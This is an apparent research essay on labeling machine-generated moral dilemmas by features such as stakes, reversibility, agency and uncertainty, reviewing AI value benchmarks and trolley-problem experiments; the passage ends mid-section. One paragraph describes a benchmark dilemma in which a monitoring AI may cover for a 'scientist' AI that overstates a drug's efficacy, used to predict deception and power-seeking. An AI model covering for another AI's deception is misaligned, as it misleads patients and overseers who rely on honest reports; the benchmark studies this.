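# Measuring the diversity of generated moral dilemmas by their morally relevant features

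## What it means for a set of dilemmas to vary in its moral features

In AI research, a moral dilemma is usually a short written scene that ends in a choice between two actions, each with reasons in its favor. Researchers present such scenes to a language model (a program that produces text, like the one behind ChatGPT), record which action it picks, and tally the picks to estimate how it ranks values such as honesty and loyalty. One scene reveals very little, so researchers need hundreds or thousands, and they now often have language models write them. How far they can trust the totals depends partly on how much the scenes differ in morally relevant ways. One way to measure this is to label every dilemma for a fixed list of features, such as how many people could get hurt, and count how often each label appears.

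### Why language models write the dilemmas

In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to turn everyday actions into dilemmas. For example, "eating a food you don't like" became a dinner where a friend has worked hard on a dish the guest can't stand. They wanted a new set because older ones mostly contained clear-cut cases, which had become easy for language models. They used a model to write it because collecting real people's dilemmas, from Reddit for instance, raises privacy problems. GPT-4 wrote over 50,000 dilemmas, and they kept 1,360.

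Scale is another reason to generate dilemmas with models. Earlier studies had borrowed a handful of scenarios from psychology, too few to show whether a model keeps the same priorities across situations. For *Right vs. Right*, Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024) therefore had two models write ten dilemmas each for every combination of a domain and a pair of values, and ended up with 1,730. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) needed far more for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, because they were looking for gaps and contradictions in model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had three models write user requests that set the two values in a pair against each other, which produced over 410,000 scenarios.

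All of these sets are built on value trade-offs, choices in which serving one value means sacrificing another. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain that trade-offs are needed because a priority is a relative ordering, which can be observed only when two values conflict. Asking a model for its priorities is a poor substitute. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which value mattered more in every pairing of 16 values, then compared the answers with the models' choices in dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy 14th in their answers but first in their choices. Across all 16 values, the two rankings had a slight negative correlation (−0.115 for GPT-4o, −0.318 for Claude).

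Chiu and colleagues turned a model's choices into a ranking of values by treating each dilemma as a match between values. In one dilemma, an AI that monitors other AIs discovers that a "scientist" AI is overstating how well an experimental drug works. Exposing the scientist AI upholds truthfulness, while covering for it protects dying children who need the drug. If the model exposes it, that counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. After 3,000 dilemmas, each value has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess federations compute from game results. Chiu and colleagues then used the values to predict risky behavior such as deception and power-seeking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ranks the same 16 values from the same collection of dilemmas.

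The final ranking places truthfulness above or below care without qualification, but each comparison behind it came from a dilemma with particular circumstances. If most of these dilemmas involved a stranger facing grave harm and a decision-maker who was a professional on duty, the ranking describes cases like that. It doesn't show what the model would do for a friend when little is at stake.

### Features, levels and profiles

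A feature is a property of a dilemma that may change people's or models' judgments about what is right. The values a feature can take are its levels. For example, "stranger" and "family" are two levels of the relationship feature. A dilemma's feature profile is the list of its levels across all the features. The eight features below come from moral psychology, where researchers have linked them to changes in people's judgments.

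- Stakes are how serious the possible harm or benefit is for the people involved, whoever is to blame.
- Reversibility is whether anyone can later undo or repair the outcome.
- Number affected is how many people the choice could harm or help.
- Relationship to the victim is how close the decision-maker is to the person at risk.
- Personal agency is how directly the decision-maker's own conduct produces the harm, including whether they act or fail to act.
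- Intention is whether the harm is a means to the decision-maker's goal or only a side effect that they foresee.
- Role obligations are the duties that come with a position, such as doctor, parent or employee.
- Uncertainty is how unsure the decision-maker must be about what each choice will lead to.

### The nurse and the gas fitter

A nurse finds that a colleague has given a patient ten times the prescribed dose of an antibiotic that can destroy hearing. She had never met the patient before this shift. He may go permanently deaf, and doctors could lower the risk if they knew. The hospital requires nurses to report such errors. The colleague, who already has one warning on file, begs her to say nothing.

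The value trade-off is honesty against loyalty. The profile has to specify which option it describes, because reporting also does harm (the colleague may lose her job). If the nurse stays silent, the harm is a serious and permanent injury to one stranger. She would bring it about by failing to act, and as a side effect, since she wants to protect her colleague and the patient's deafness does not help her do that. She has a professional duty to report, and the injury is possible but not certain.

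The next story has almost entirely different nouns from the last one but exactly the same profile. A gas fitter notices that his workmate left a boiler flue unsealed in the flat of a woman neither of them knows. Carbon monoxide may build up and permanently damage her brain, or the draft may carry it away. The firm requires fitters to report faults, and only the firm can arrange to get back into the flat. The workmate, one mistake away from dismissal, begs him to say nothing.

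A third dilemma is set on the ward again, with the same drug, colleague and plea. This time the patient is the nurse's brother, and the overdose is so large that he will certainly lose his hearing unless doctors step in. The colleague wants the nurse not only to stay silent but also to write the prescribed dose into the chart, so that doctors will rule out an overdose.

| Feature | Nurse, first version | Gas fitter | Nurse, second version |
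| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stakes | serious injury | serious injury | serious injury |
| Reversibility | permanent | permanent | permanent |
| Number affected | one | one | one |
| Relationship to the victim | stranger | stranger | family |
| Personal agency | fails to act | fails to act | acts |
| Intention | side effect | side effect | side effect |
| Role obligations | duty to report | duty to report | duty to report |
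| Uncertainty | harm possible | harm possible | harm certain |

It is easy to write more stories like the gas fitter's, such as one about a ski technician and a badly set binding, or an optician and a missed scan. A hundred of these stories would each have a different setting and different characters, but a researcher who used them would be asking the model the same moral question every time: does a professional keep quiet for a colleague's sake when a stranger may suffer a permanent injury? The repetition would show whether the model's answer stays the same when the setting changes. But if the model reports the colleague in 98 of the hundred stories, the researcher has learned nothing about how it responds to cases involving brothers or falsified charts.

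Conversely, someone removing near-duplicates from a set might well delete the second nurse story, even though it differs from the first in three of the eight features.

Real sets contain similar dilemmas like these. One in *OMIT the Action* (2026) is also about whether to report a hospital colleague, but this colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients, and a report would probably cut off their supply. Here reporting endangers patients, whereas in the nurse's case staying silent does. In the sample answer, the model favored continuing the supply. Labeling both dilemmas "healthcare, reporting a colleague" would hide why a model might answer them differently.

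### Topics and value pairs

Most sets of dilemmas come with topic labels such as "healthcare". A topic describes a dilemma's setting or subject, which can suggest a morally relevant feature but doesn't determine whether the dilemma has it. For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi sorted their dilemmas into 17 topics and sampled 80 from each. One topic is "role (duty & responsibility)", and their example is a doctor in a war zone who has medicine for only one of two patients. But managers and coaches also have duties that come with their roles, and the example for "workplace" is a manager with a needy new team member, while the one for "young people & rule & game" is a basketball coach with a disrespectful star player. Sampling 80 dilemmas per topic therefore doesn't show how many of the 1,360 dilemmas involve a role obligation.

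The pair of values in conflict is another separate feature. All three stories in the table set honesty against loyalty. So does an example from *Right vs. Right*, in which a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife and must decide whether to tell her sister-in-law. Nobody in that example risks physical injury, and the woman has no professional role. When models in that study gave the same answer to all four wordings of a question, they chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time on average. How well this result generalizes depends on whether the study's truth-and-loyalty dilemmas were mostly like the one about the brother, mostly like the one about the nurse, or a mixture, and a list of domains and value pairs doesn't show which.

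A single instruction can also push a whole set toward one profile without changing its topics. *MoReBench* (2025) lengthened its scenarios by instructing a model to preserve the setting and core relationships but raise the stakes, adding conflicting loyalties, professional and legal risks, time pressure and incomplete information. If the model complied each time, dilemmas that began with different profiles would all have ended up with high stakes, a role conflict and an uncertain outcome.

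### How researchers usually report variety

Studies of generated dilemmas mostly count topics and values, or measure how much the texts differ. Work by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues illustrates a weakness of the text measures. They wrote 36 scenario templates and had GPT-4o turn each one, under a given experimental condition, into five full questions. To check that the five weren't too alike, they scored their similarity with TF-IDF, which compares texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Identical texts score 1, and the average was 0.188, which they took as sufficient diversity. But by their own description, the template and the condition fix the structure of the decision and GPT-4o only supplies the narration, so the five questions tell the same problem in different ways, and one would expect their word overlap to be low.

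Embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, do better than word counts but have the same problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues selected scenarios one at a time, always taking the one farthest from those already chosen, and stopped once the next candidate lay within a distance of 0.4 of one they had. This left about 300,000 scenarios. They printed pairs of scenarios to show what the distances mean. In the pair at 0.4, one parent considers running a renewable energy startup and the other considers co-founding a startup, both at 70 to 80 hours a week. Both have two young children, a struggling spouse, a child who wants a soccer coach, and a father who was never home. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues say that scenarios at this distance tend to share a topic, and that they kept them because models may still respond differently.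 That is reasonable for finding disagreements between models, but 300,000 would greatly overstate the number of distinct moral situations.

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of a set's variety in *D2VBench*, a benchmark of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. They began with 158 value concepts, which experts arranged in a hierarchy. For each concept, a language model wrote as many basic scenarios as it could, listed the main roles in each, and then wrote a first-person dilemma for a role in the scenario. The team used an embedding model to remove near-duplicate scenarios and dilemmas. Human annotators then discarded weak dilemmas and added complications to the rest. Finally, the team drew a semantic map of 2,500 dilemmas, placing those with similar concrete scenes close together. Labels such as "school", "hospital" and "border" are scattered across the map. They describe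 it as qualitative, not as a strict clustering analysis.

This is careful work, and it supports the claim that the scenes are varied. It doesn't show that the moral features are, because such a map would probably place the nurse and the gas fitter far apart and the two nurse stories almost on top of each other. The four dilemmas that Hao and colleagues print in full give some reason to wonder whether the features vary as much as the scenes. Their narrators are a pesticide dealer facing a boycott, a property company's lawyer whose job is at risk over broken security cameras, a craft teacher in a wheelchair whose event has lost its ramp, and a team coordinator on probation. The value concepts range from environmental safety to teamwork, but all four narrators hold an occupational role and have their own livelihood or standing at stake, and in each case a group of other people stands to lose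 as well. Four examples can't establish a pattern across 10,000 dilemmas, but a lean in that direction wouldn't be surprising, since the generation prompt asked for internal struggles and external obstacles and suggested interpersonal pressure and economic constraints as sources. Labelling the dilemmas by feature would show whether the lean exists.

### Where the feature approach comes from

The approach draws on three sources, since no single field offers it as a finished method. It takes the features from moral psychology and the practice of labeling texts by written rules from annotation work. From experimental design it takes the idea of choosing the mix of levels in advance instead of discovering it afterward.

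*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) used a model to annotate 135 dilemmas from Reddit. The model rated each dilemma's severity, defined as the seriousness of what is at stake "independent of who is at fault", and recorded who was affected and whether any of them were vulnerable. It labeled every post three times, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones. They dropped reversibility and several other dimensions from an earlier version of the rubric, largely because ratings on them correlated so strongly with severity. Two features can therefore be distinct in definition but very hard to separate in an actual collection of dilemmas.

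In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) come closest to designing a set whose moral features vary. To avoid repeating one template "with superficial rewordings", they crossed six moral conflicts with five relationships, five settings and five complications, and had a model write one dilemma for each of the 750 combinations. They kept the 196 on which three models, including the one that wrote the dilemmas, disagreed strongly enough about what to do. Relationship is a feature in the sense used here, and the complications include irreversibility and a 50% chance of failure. But each combination has only one complication, so no combination requires both. The design has no axis for stakes, number affected, agency or intention. None of the sets examined here, including *DailyDilemmas* and *D2VBench*, reports all eight features.

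## How stakes, reversibility, numbers and uncertainty change human judgment

Four of the eight features describe outcomes: how bad the harm could be, whether it could be undone, how many people it would affect, and how certain it is. The case for labeling one of these features is strongest if changing that feature alone changes how people judge a dilemma. Psychologists have run experiments that come close to testing this for numbers and uncertainty. The evidence on stakes is less direct, and there is hardly any on reversibility.

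Most of the experiments use sacrificial dilemmas, in which a person can save several lives only by killing someone. In the *switch* version of the trolley problem, the person diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In the *footbridge* version, they push a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Psychologists call killing the one the utilitarian choice, because it leaves the most people alive. These dilemmas suit experiments because a researcher can change a number or a probability without changing the rest of the story. But the harm is nearly always death, so it's unclear how far the results apply to dilemmas about exam cheating or a friend's bad cooking.

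### Stakes

Stakes are best judged per person. A bus crash that breaks thirty people's arms then has the same stakes as a fall that breaks one person's arm, and the number feature captures the difference.

The definition of stakes excludes blame because people find it hard to judge harm and blame separately. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants, comparing harmful outcomes with neutral ones. After a harmful outcome, participants thought the harm had been more probable, and therefore saw more negligence and culpability. Someone labeling stakes might similarly rate a harm as worse partly because the person who caused it looks careless.

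Blame can also rise when nobody gets hurt. Nautilus' *How considering false histories changes our moral judgments* describes experiments by a researcher named Young in which a father, Mitch, reasonably believes that his son will stay out of the bath. In some versions, the son gets in and enjoys himself. Participants still blamed Mitch more when his belief was false than when it was true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a related case. Jill can prescribe drug A, which will certainly fall short of a perfect cure, or she can prescribe B or C. One of those would cure the patient and the other would kill, but she doesn't know which is which. We would blame her for prescribing B even if it happened to be the cure. The patient's life is at stake when she prescribes B, whether or not she gets lucky. So the label should depend on the outcomes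 that were possible when the choice was made, not on how the story ends.

It is harder to say how judgment changes as the harm gets worse, because sacrificial dilemmas fix the harm at death. Tools for measuring individual differences have the same restriction. *To kill or not to kill* (Ni, Burns and colleagues, 2023) reviewed measures of "high-stakes" moral decision-making and included only those with life-and-death content or sacrificial dilemmas. Of the 20 studies that qualified, 17 used dilemmas. The review set this limit because guidelines often settle cases from business or education, whereas people agree less about life and death. That is a fair reason for a review of individual differences, but it concerns how much people agree rather than how severe the harm is. People can also disagree strongly about low-stakes cases that no guideline settles, such as a white lie at a funeral.

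Tyszka and Zaleskiewicz tested whether moral judgments respond to both the severity and the probability of harm to others, and they connect how sensitive people are to these factors with how people feel about the problem. This complicates writing dilemmas that vary in severity, because a worse injury usually comes with a more upsetting description.

The evidence best supports a boundary between some harm and none. A scale of minor, serious and fatal harm is reasonable, with a separate level for fatal harm because so much of the research concerns it. But the experiments don't show that the step from minor to serious harm changes judgment as much as the step from serious to fatal, or even that both steps change it.

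### Numbers: the count or the ratio

The number of people affected is hard to label because it is unclear which count matters. If a plan kills 10 people to save 20, a reader could respond to the 20 saved, the 10 killed, the net gain of 10 lives, or the ratio of two saved for each one killed.

Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, started from a theory that accepting a killing for the greater good takes mental effort. In three experiments, they put participants under mental load or time pressure and varied the ratio of people killed to people saved. They found that the utilitarian answer could become effortless if the ratio was good enough, such as one killed to save 500. This finding calls for caution because other researchers have had trouble reproducing effects of mental load and time pressure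 on moral judgment. Also, as Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond killing one to save five*, everyone in some of the scenarios would die if nobody acted, including the victim. It is much easier to accept killing someone who is about to die anyway, so these scenarios don't show how the ratio affects judgment when the victim would otherwise live.

Ryazanov and colleagues therefore used victims who would otherwise survive. In their first study, Harry's plan to save a group from a terrorist attack requires the death of a bystander, or of 99 people in one version. Each of 110 participants read one version and rated how confident they were that Harry should go ahead, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should). A second study, with 135 participants, changed the size of the groups but kept the ratio between them at two to one.

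| Plan | Saved per person killed | Net lives saved | Mean rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First study: kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | 1 | −2.23 |
| First study: kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| First study: kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 99 | 2.20 |
| Second study: kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.16 |
| Second study: kill 10 to save 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.00 |
| Second study: kill 100 to save 200 | 2 | 100 | 0.27 |

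The first two plans both save a net one life, yet participants rated them more than two points apart. The last three save a net 1, 10 and 100 lives, and their ratings barely differ (p = .765). Participants therefore seem to judge by the ratio of people killed to people saved rather than by the net gain. The number killed doesn't explain the results either, since killing 100 people to save 200 got about the same rating as killing one to save two.

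The second study was large enough to detect only a medium-to-large effect, so its null result does not rule out a smaller one. Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any effect of the net gain must be much smaller than the effect of the ratio. The ratio had a large effect in the first study, where the version that participants read accounted for 31% of the variation in their ratings. The researchers also repeated the second study with 129 people and a more detailed story, in which Bob can destroy a stray missile before it hits a house, but the explosion will kill people in a field below. Again it made no clear difference whether he would kill 1 to save 2, 10 to save 20 or 100 to save 200.

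Ryazanov and colleagues read their results as support for threshold deontology, the view that killing is wrong unless enough good comes of it. In the first study, 27% of participants favored killing 99 to save 100, 48% favored killing one to save two, and 80% favored killing one to save 100. If everyone either always counted lives or always refused to kill, these percentages would be equal. Each person saw only one version, so the data can't show any individual's threshold. But participants were assigned to versions at random, so the gap between 27% and 80% suggests that around half would have changed their answer with the ratio.

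Bartels (2008) found that people's judgments depend on the number of lives at stake, but also on their emotional reactions to the act and how much they let those reactions guide them. Participants were far more willing to kill one to save two in the missile story (a mean of 2.00) than in Harry's case (−0.16). Ryazanov and colleagues point to the added detail, in line with earlier findings that people are readier to act in concrete situations. However, Harry's plan can't work unless the bystander dies, while the people in the field are only in the way of the explosion. The harm is therefore a means in Harry's case and a side effect in the missile story, and the comparison can't separate the effect of this difference from that of the added detail.

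Labels for generated dilemmas should therefore record how many people each option would harm, so that the ratio can be calculated from the two counts. If a set has dilemmas with one, ten and a hundred victims but the ratio is always two to one, labeling by number of victims makes the set look varied, though readers may well treat all of the dilemmas as the same case. The ratio doesn't need fine levels. In a later study with the missile story, ratings were similar for ratios of 1.25 and 2 (1.41 and 1.86) and clearly higher for a ratio of 5 (2.97). Together with the first study, this supports something like four levels: about equal, up to twice as many, several times as many, and a hundred times as many or more. Nobody has shown that the same boundaries hold when the harm is a lost job, so they are only a starting point for other dilemmas.

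### Stated probabilities

The uncertainty feature covers only doubt about facts. Someone can know all the facts and still be unsure which moral rule applies, and Theisen found that ordinary people's uncertainty divides roughly into these two kinds. Almost any good dilemma involves doubt about which rule applies, so labeling that doubt would do little to distinguish dilemmas.

Readers may be unsure of the facts in a story for three reasons. The story may give a probability, as a number or a word like "might", it may present an outcome as certain but leave readers unconvinced, or it may omit the information. Experiments on each suggest that a single label, "uncertain", would group quite different dilemmas together.

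Kortenkamp and Moore (2014), in *Ethics Under Uncertainty*, had 140 college students read sacrificial dilemmas whose consequences were either certain ("will") or uncertain ("might"). The students rated killing one person to save many as less appropriate and less moral when the consequences were uncertain. In a follow-up experiment, neither the change in expected value (each outcome multiplied by its probability) nor a wish to avoid the worst case could fully explain the effect.

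To find out what probability does apart from expected value, Ryazanov and colleagues extended their ratio to uncertain outcomes:

expected ratio = (number saved × probability of saving them) ÷ (number killed × probability of killing them)

A plan that saves two people at a 2% risk of killing one has an expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost of 2 ÷ 0.02, or 100. Participants in the first study gave this plan a mean rating of 2.04, close to the 2.20 they gave to certainly killing one person to save 100. They gave certainly killing one to save two only 0.11, so lowering the risk made the plan much more acceptable when the numbers of people stayed the same.

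A larger study, with 616 participants, varied the risk of killing from 1% to 100% and adjusted the number of people at risk so that the expected ratio of people killed to people saved stayed the same. For example, participants judged a 1% chance of killing 100 people to save five, or a certainty of killing one to save five. The probability had no significant effect. Since a lower risk always came with more people exposed to it, this means that the two changes roughly canceled out, not that participants ignored the probability.

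Probability and group size did not cancel out when the uncertainty was about saving people. In the final study, 603 participants judged whether Bob should take an action certain to kill some people to protect others from a missile that might hit them. At the same expected ratio, 84% favored doing so when the missile was certain to hit, but only 40% did when it had a 1% chance of hitting a much larger group. Ryazanov and colleagues describe this as aversion to uncertain saving, and estimate that participants would accept about half as much expected good if it was certain. The uncertainty in this story is about whether the people need saving. People might respond differently if the uncertainty were about whether a plan would save people who would otherwise die.

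So a dilemma needs separate labels for how certain the harm is and how certain the benefit is. In the nurse's story, "harm possible" describes the patient's risk of deafness if she says nothing. The label doesn't cover the chance that the doctors will save his hearing if she speaks up, which these results suggest could matter more.

Judgments also depend on the level of risk that people already face. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, asked 1,019 people about plans that changed existing risks. In half of the versions, a plan would certainly save two people but raise four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points. On average, one more bystander would die, wherever the risk started. Yet the mean rating fell as the starting risk rose, from 1.55 when the risk went from 0% to 25%, to 1.19 from 25% to 50%,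 0.89 from 50% to 75%, and −0.55 from 75% to 100%. In the other versions, killing one person would lower the risk to a group of eight by the same amount, and the starting risk made no reliable difference.

One explanation for the drop at the end is that participants looked mostly at the final level of risk, and saw four certain deaths in exchange for two lives. In a later study from the same series, participants' ratings of how harmful the action was explained part of the effect. The stakes label may therefore also reflect probability, because a person asked how harmful an action is may well consider how likely the harm is. If a set has only two levels for the probability of harm, "certain" and "uncertain" are good choices.

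People also differ in how they weigh risks to others. Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, found wide differences in whether people would choose to rescue more people with a lower chance of success or fewer with a higher chance. An average effect of uncertainty can hide people who react in opposite directions.

### Foresight and hindsight

A story can also remove uncertainty by revealing the outcome. *Moral Hindsight* (Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer, 2017) used six dilemmas in which an expert or a government considers an action that could prevent a serious harm but might have bad side effects. In one, a government could grow genetically modified corn to prevent famine, at the risk of causing allergies and destroying food chains. A third of the participants judged the action without knowing the outcome. The rest learned that the action had been taken and whether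 the side effects had occurred.

Each of the 671 participants in the analysis judged one dilemma. Of those who didn't know the outcome, 31% called the action impermissible, compared with 43% of those who knew the side effects had occurred and 19% of those who knew they hadn't. Both differences from the first group are small by the usual standards (Cohen's h of about 0.25 and 0.28), and the difference between the two groups who knew the outcome is medium-sized (0.53).

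Participants' estimates of probability moved in the same direction. They had to say how likely the side effects had been, as if they didn't know what happened. The average estimate was 46% when they didn't know the outcome, 61% after a bad outcome and 29% after a good one. This fits Kneer and Skoczeń's finding that an outcome changes how probable it seems to have been, which in turn changes how much people blame. But in a dilemma about state credit for a failing company, people who didn't know the outcome thought the side effects more likely than people who knew they had occurred.

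Fleischhut and colleagues also asked participants for the main reason behind their judgment. The 274 who chose a trade-off between costs and benefits showed the hindsight effect in their moral judgments. The other 397 adjusted their probabilities in the same way, but their moral judgments didn't change with the outcome. This suggests that probability matters mainly to people who weigh consequences. This result is weaker than the main one because participants picked a reason after they had judged, and some may have picked one to fit that judgment.

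Together with Kortenkamp and Moore's results, this shows why certainty does not always shift judgments in the same direction. Certainty made an action look worse when harm was certain and better when the absence of harm was certain. It also means that if a set includes both dilemmas that stop at the choice and dilemmas that report the outcome, it should label which is which. Otherwise, a writer's habit of reporting outcomes could change the answers even when the choice is the same.

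### Whether readers believe the story

Readers of sacrificial dilemmas mostly don't accept that the stated outcomes are certain, although the dilemmas usually present them that way and researchers usually assume that readers go along with it. Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, gave 84 people 18 common dilemmas, all with one life against five. After each choice, participants estimated how likely the stated outcomes were. They were fully certain that killing the one would save the five in only 14% of cases, and that the victim would die in 38%.

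The doubts also varied from story to story. On average, participants gave the five an 84% chance of surviving if they diverted the trolley in *switch*, but only 69% if they pushed the man in *footbridge*. The lower estimate is reasonable, since it's hard to see how one man's body would stop a trolley. In *switch*, 55% chose to kill, compared with 24% in *footbridge*. Psychologists commonly attribute this gap to the physical act of pushing, but part of it may come from participants doubting that the push would work. Doubt is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the type of dilemma still predicted choices after Shou and colleagues had accounted for these beliefs.

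People may have chosen first and then adjusted their probability estimates to justify the choice. Shou and colleagues checked for this by repeating four dilemmas with an obviously better third option added, such as a ventilation lock-down that stops the toxic fumes from reaching anyone. Someone who takes that option has no need to defend killing or refusing to kill, yet the estimates for those two choices stayed about the same. In *The Effect of Probability Anchors on Moral Decision Making*, Brand and Oaksford added information to dilemmas to raise or lower readers' probability estimates before they judged. Fleischhut and colleagues cite that work as evidence that people take probability into account when they judge.

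In a second study, Shou and colleagues changed only the wording. Of 272 participants, about half read that the outcomes "will" happen and the others read that they had a "100% chance" of happening. Willingness to kill was higher with the "100% chance" wording in all seven dilemmas for which they list figures, rising from 36% to 43% in *footbridge* and from 71% to 81% in a dilemma about an overloaded lifeboat. People may not fully believe even explicit statements about outcomes. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018) found across seven studies with 968 participants that readers replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates, which influenced their judgments.

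A label of "harm certain" describes what the text states, which may not be what a reader believes. The label is weakest when the story is implausible. If one dilemma states that a surgeon is certain to save someone with a routine operation, and another that a man is certain to save someone by stopping a train with a backpack, readers will not treat them alike. Asking a few people how likely they find the outcomes would be a quick way to reveal the difference.

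Leaving information out of a dilemma can also change how people judge it. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* summarizes experiments by Kusev and colleagues, who found that people made more utilitarian choices when the dilemma spelled out the full consequences of each option. They also decided fastest when they had the full information and chose to save the five. So readers of an incomplete story don't simply judge the facts it gives, and they may fill the gaps in different ways. Fleischhut and colleagues asked people in a pilot study whether anything was missing from the dilemmas, then either added it or stated in the text that nobody knew it. A labeler can record such a statement as a fact about what the decision-maker knows.

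### Reversibility

A direct test of reversibility would need pairs of dilemmas with equally severe harms, one permanent and the other not. Such tests seem to be very rare, and none of the experiments described so far is one. Sacrificial dilemmas can't provide this test, because death is permanent and also the most severe harm they involve. The dilemmas by Fleischhut and colleagues do differ in permanence: one risks needless breast surgery, which is irreversible, and another risks the bankruptcy of start-ups, whose founders can try again. But those two dilemmas also differ in the kind of harm, the action and the person deciding, so a difference in judgment would be weak evidence about the effect of permanence.

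The main obstacle to separating the effect of permanence from that of severity is that permanence is partly what makes a harm severe. Being deaf for life is worse than being deaf for a week because it lasts longer, so people are right to rate it as more severe. Making an injury permanent therefore also makes it more severe. To hold severity fixed, an experimenter would have to make the permanent harm milder in some other way, for example by comparing a permanently numb fingertip with a broken leg that heals in three months, and check that people rate the two as equally bad. But the injuries would then differ in other ways too, so the experimenter would need many such pairs to attribute the result to permanence.

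There is still an ethical case for including both reversible and irreversible choices in a set of dilemmas, even if psychologists haven't yet measured the separate effect of reversibility. People who act on incomplete information sometimes get it wrong, and a reversible choice lets them correct the mistake. Suppose a manager suspects an employee of theft. She can suspend him on full pay and reinstate him if he turns out to be innocent, or she can tell every other firm in town, which she can never take back. Many people would say she needs much stronger evidence to tell the other firms, and the severity of the harm may not fully explain why. Repair also matters to the victim, who can receive an apology and compensation for some harms but not others.

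The case for dropping the reversibility label is that it may add little information beyond stakes. If nearly all the permanent harms in a set are severe and nearly all the temporary ones are mild, a labeler who knows the stakes can guess the reversibility. Counting both then makes the set look more varied than it is. Researchers who annotated Reddit dilemmas removed reversibility from their rubric because of correlations like this, and existing experiments give no strong reason to put it back.

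A reversibility label is nearly useless for a set of dilemmas in which most of the harms are deaths. When most are not fatal, the label is worth keeping if the writers deliberately include both small permanent harms, such as a scar or an exposed secret, and grave harms that people recover from, such as a long illness or a year in prison on a false charge. No one can currently justify more than two levels, repairable and permanent.

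## How agency, intention, relationships and roles change human judgment

In both *switch* and *footbridge*, one person dies and five live. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the man, so they must be responding to something other than the death toll. The four remaining features (personal agency, intention, relationship to the victim and role obligations) describe things other than the outcome. Psychologists have studied agency and intention closely with trolley cases. There is less evidence on relationships and roles, but a larger share of it comes from everyday life.

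### What differs between the switch and the footbridge

Someone who pushes a man off the footbridge kills him with their own strength, while someone at the switch kills by means of a machine. The pusher also needs the victim, because his body stops the trolley, whereas the person at the switch would prefer the side track to be empty. The victim's death is a means in the footbridge case and a side effect in the switch case, and many philosophers hold that harming someone as a means is worse (the doctrine of double effect). Both cases involve an act, but a small change to the story can turn the act into an omission, for example if someone declines to stop a man from falling.

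Since *switch* and *footbridge* differ in both force and intention, comparing them can't show which one matters. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, therefore wrote pairs of stories that differ in one respect only. Four of their stories involve a runaway boxcar heading for five people:

- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body slows the boxcar.
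- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge, for the same purpose.
- Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling, but doesn't, so that his body slows the boxcar.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track, and the lever also drops a man in front of it there.

Participants rated each choice from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The table shows how much worse they rated the first person in each pair. The effect size, d, is the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between participants.

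| Pair | What the first person does differently | Difference in rating | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evan and Jeff | acts instead of failing to act | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Evan and Dennis | uses the death as a means | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Frank and Evan | touches the victim | 1.07 | 0.62 |

The full study had 332 participants and 18 pairs of dilemmas, six for each distinction. The difference was in the expected direction in all 18 pairs and statistically significant in 17. But its size varied widely with the story, so a single pair gives a poor estimate of how much a feature matters. The effect size d ranged from 0.13 to 0.84 for acts and omissions, from 0.15 to 0.70 for means and side effects, and from 0.07 to 0.62 for contact.

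Cushman and colleagues also showed participants pairs of cases they had rated differently and asked them to explain why. For acts and omissions, 81% of the explanations named a difference that could account for the ratings, compared with 60% for contact and 32% for means and side effects. In 22% of the explanations for means and side effects, people said they were unsure how to justify their answers, and in 17% they denied that the two cases differed morally. People can evidently respond to the distinction between means and side effects without being able to state it, so someone who labels dilemmas by what seems morally important to them could easily miss it.

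The distinctions between acts and omissions and between means and side effects may not be specific to morality. Cushman and Young (2011) found that both change how people represent events in nonmoral terms, and that these representations help explain the distinctions' effect on moral judgment.

### Muscles, not contact

Frank touches his victim and also moves him with his own muscles. To find out which of these people object to, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) defined personal force in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. An agent applies personal force when their muscles generate the force that directly hits the victim. Pushing someone with a pole therefore counts, but shooting them doesn't, because the explosion drives the bullet. Dropping them through a trap door doesn't count either, because gravity moves them.

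Greene and colleagues had between 72 and 160 people judge each of four versions of *footbridge*. The agent, Joe, pushed the man by hand, pushed him with a pole, opened a trap door with a switch while standing next to him, or opened it from a distance. It made no significant difference whether Joe stood near the man (p = .74) or touched him (p = .23). People judged using the pole significantly less acceptable than using the nearby switch (p = .006, d = 0.40).

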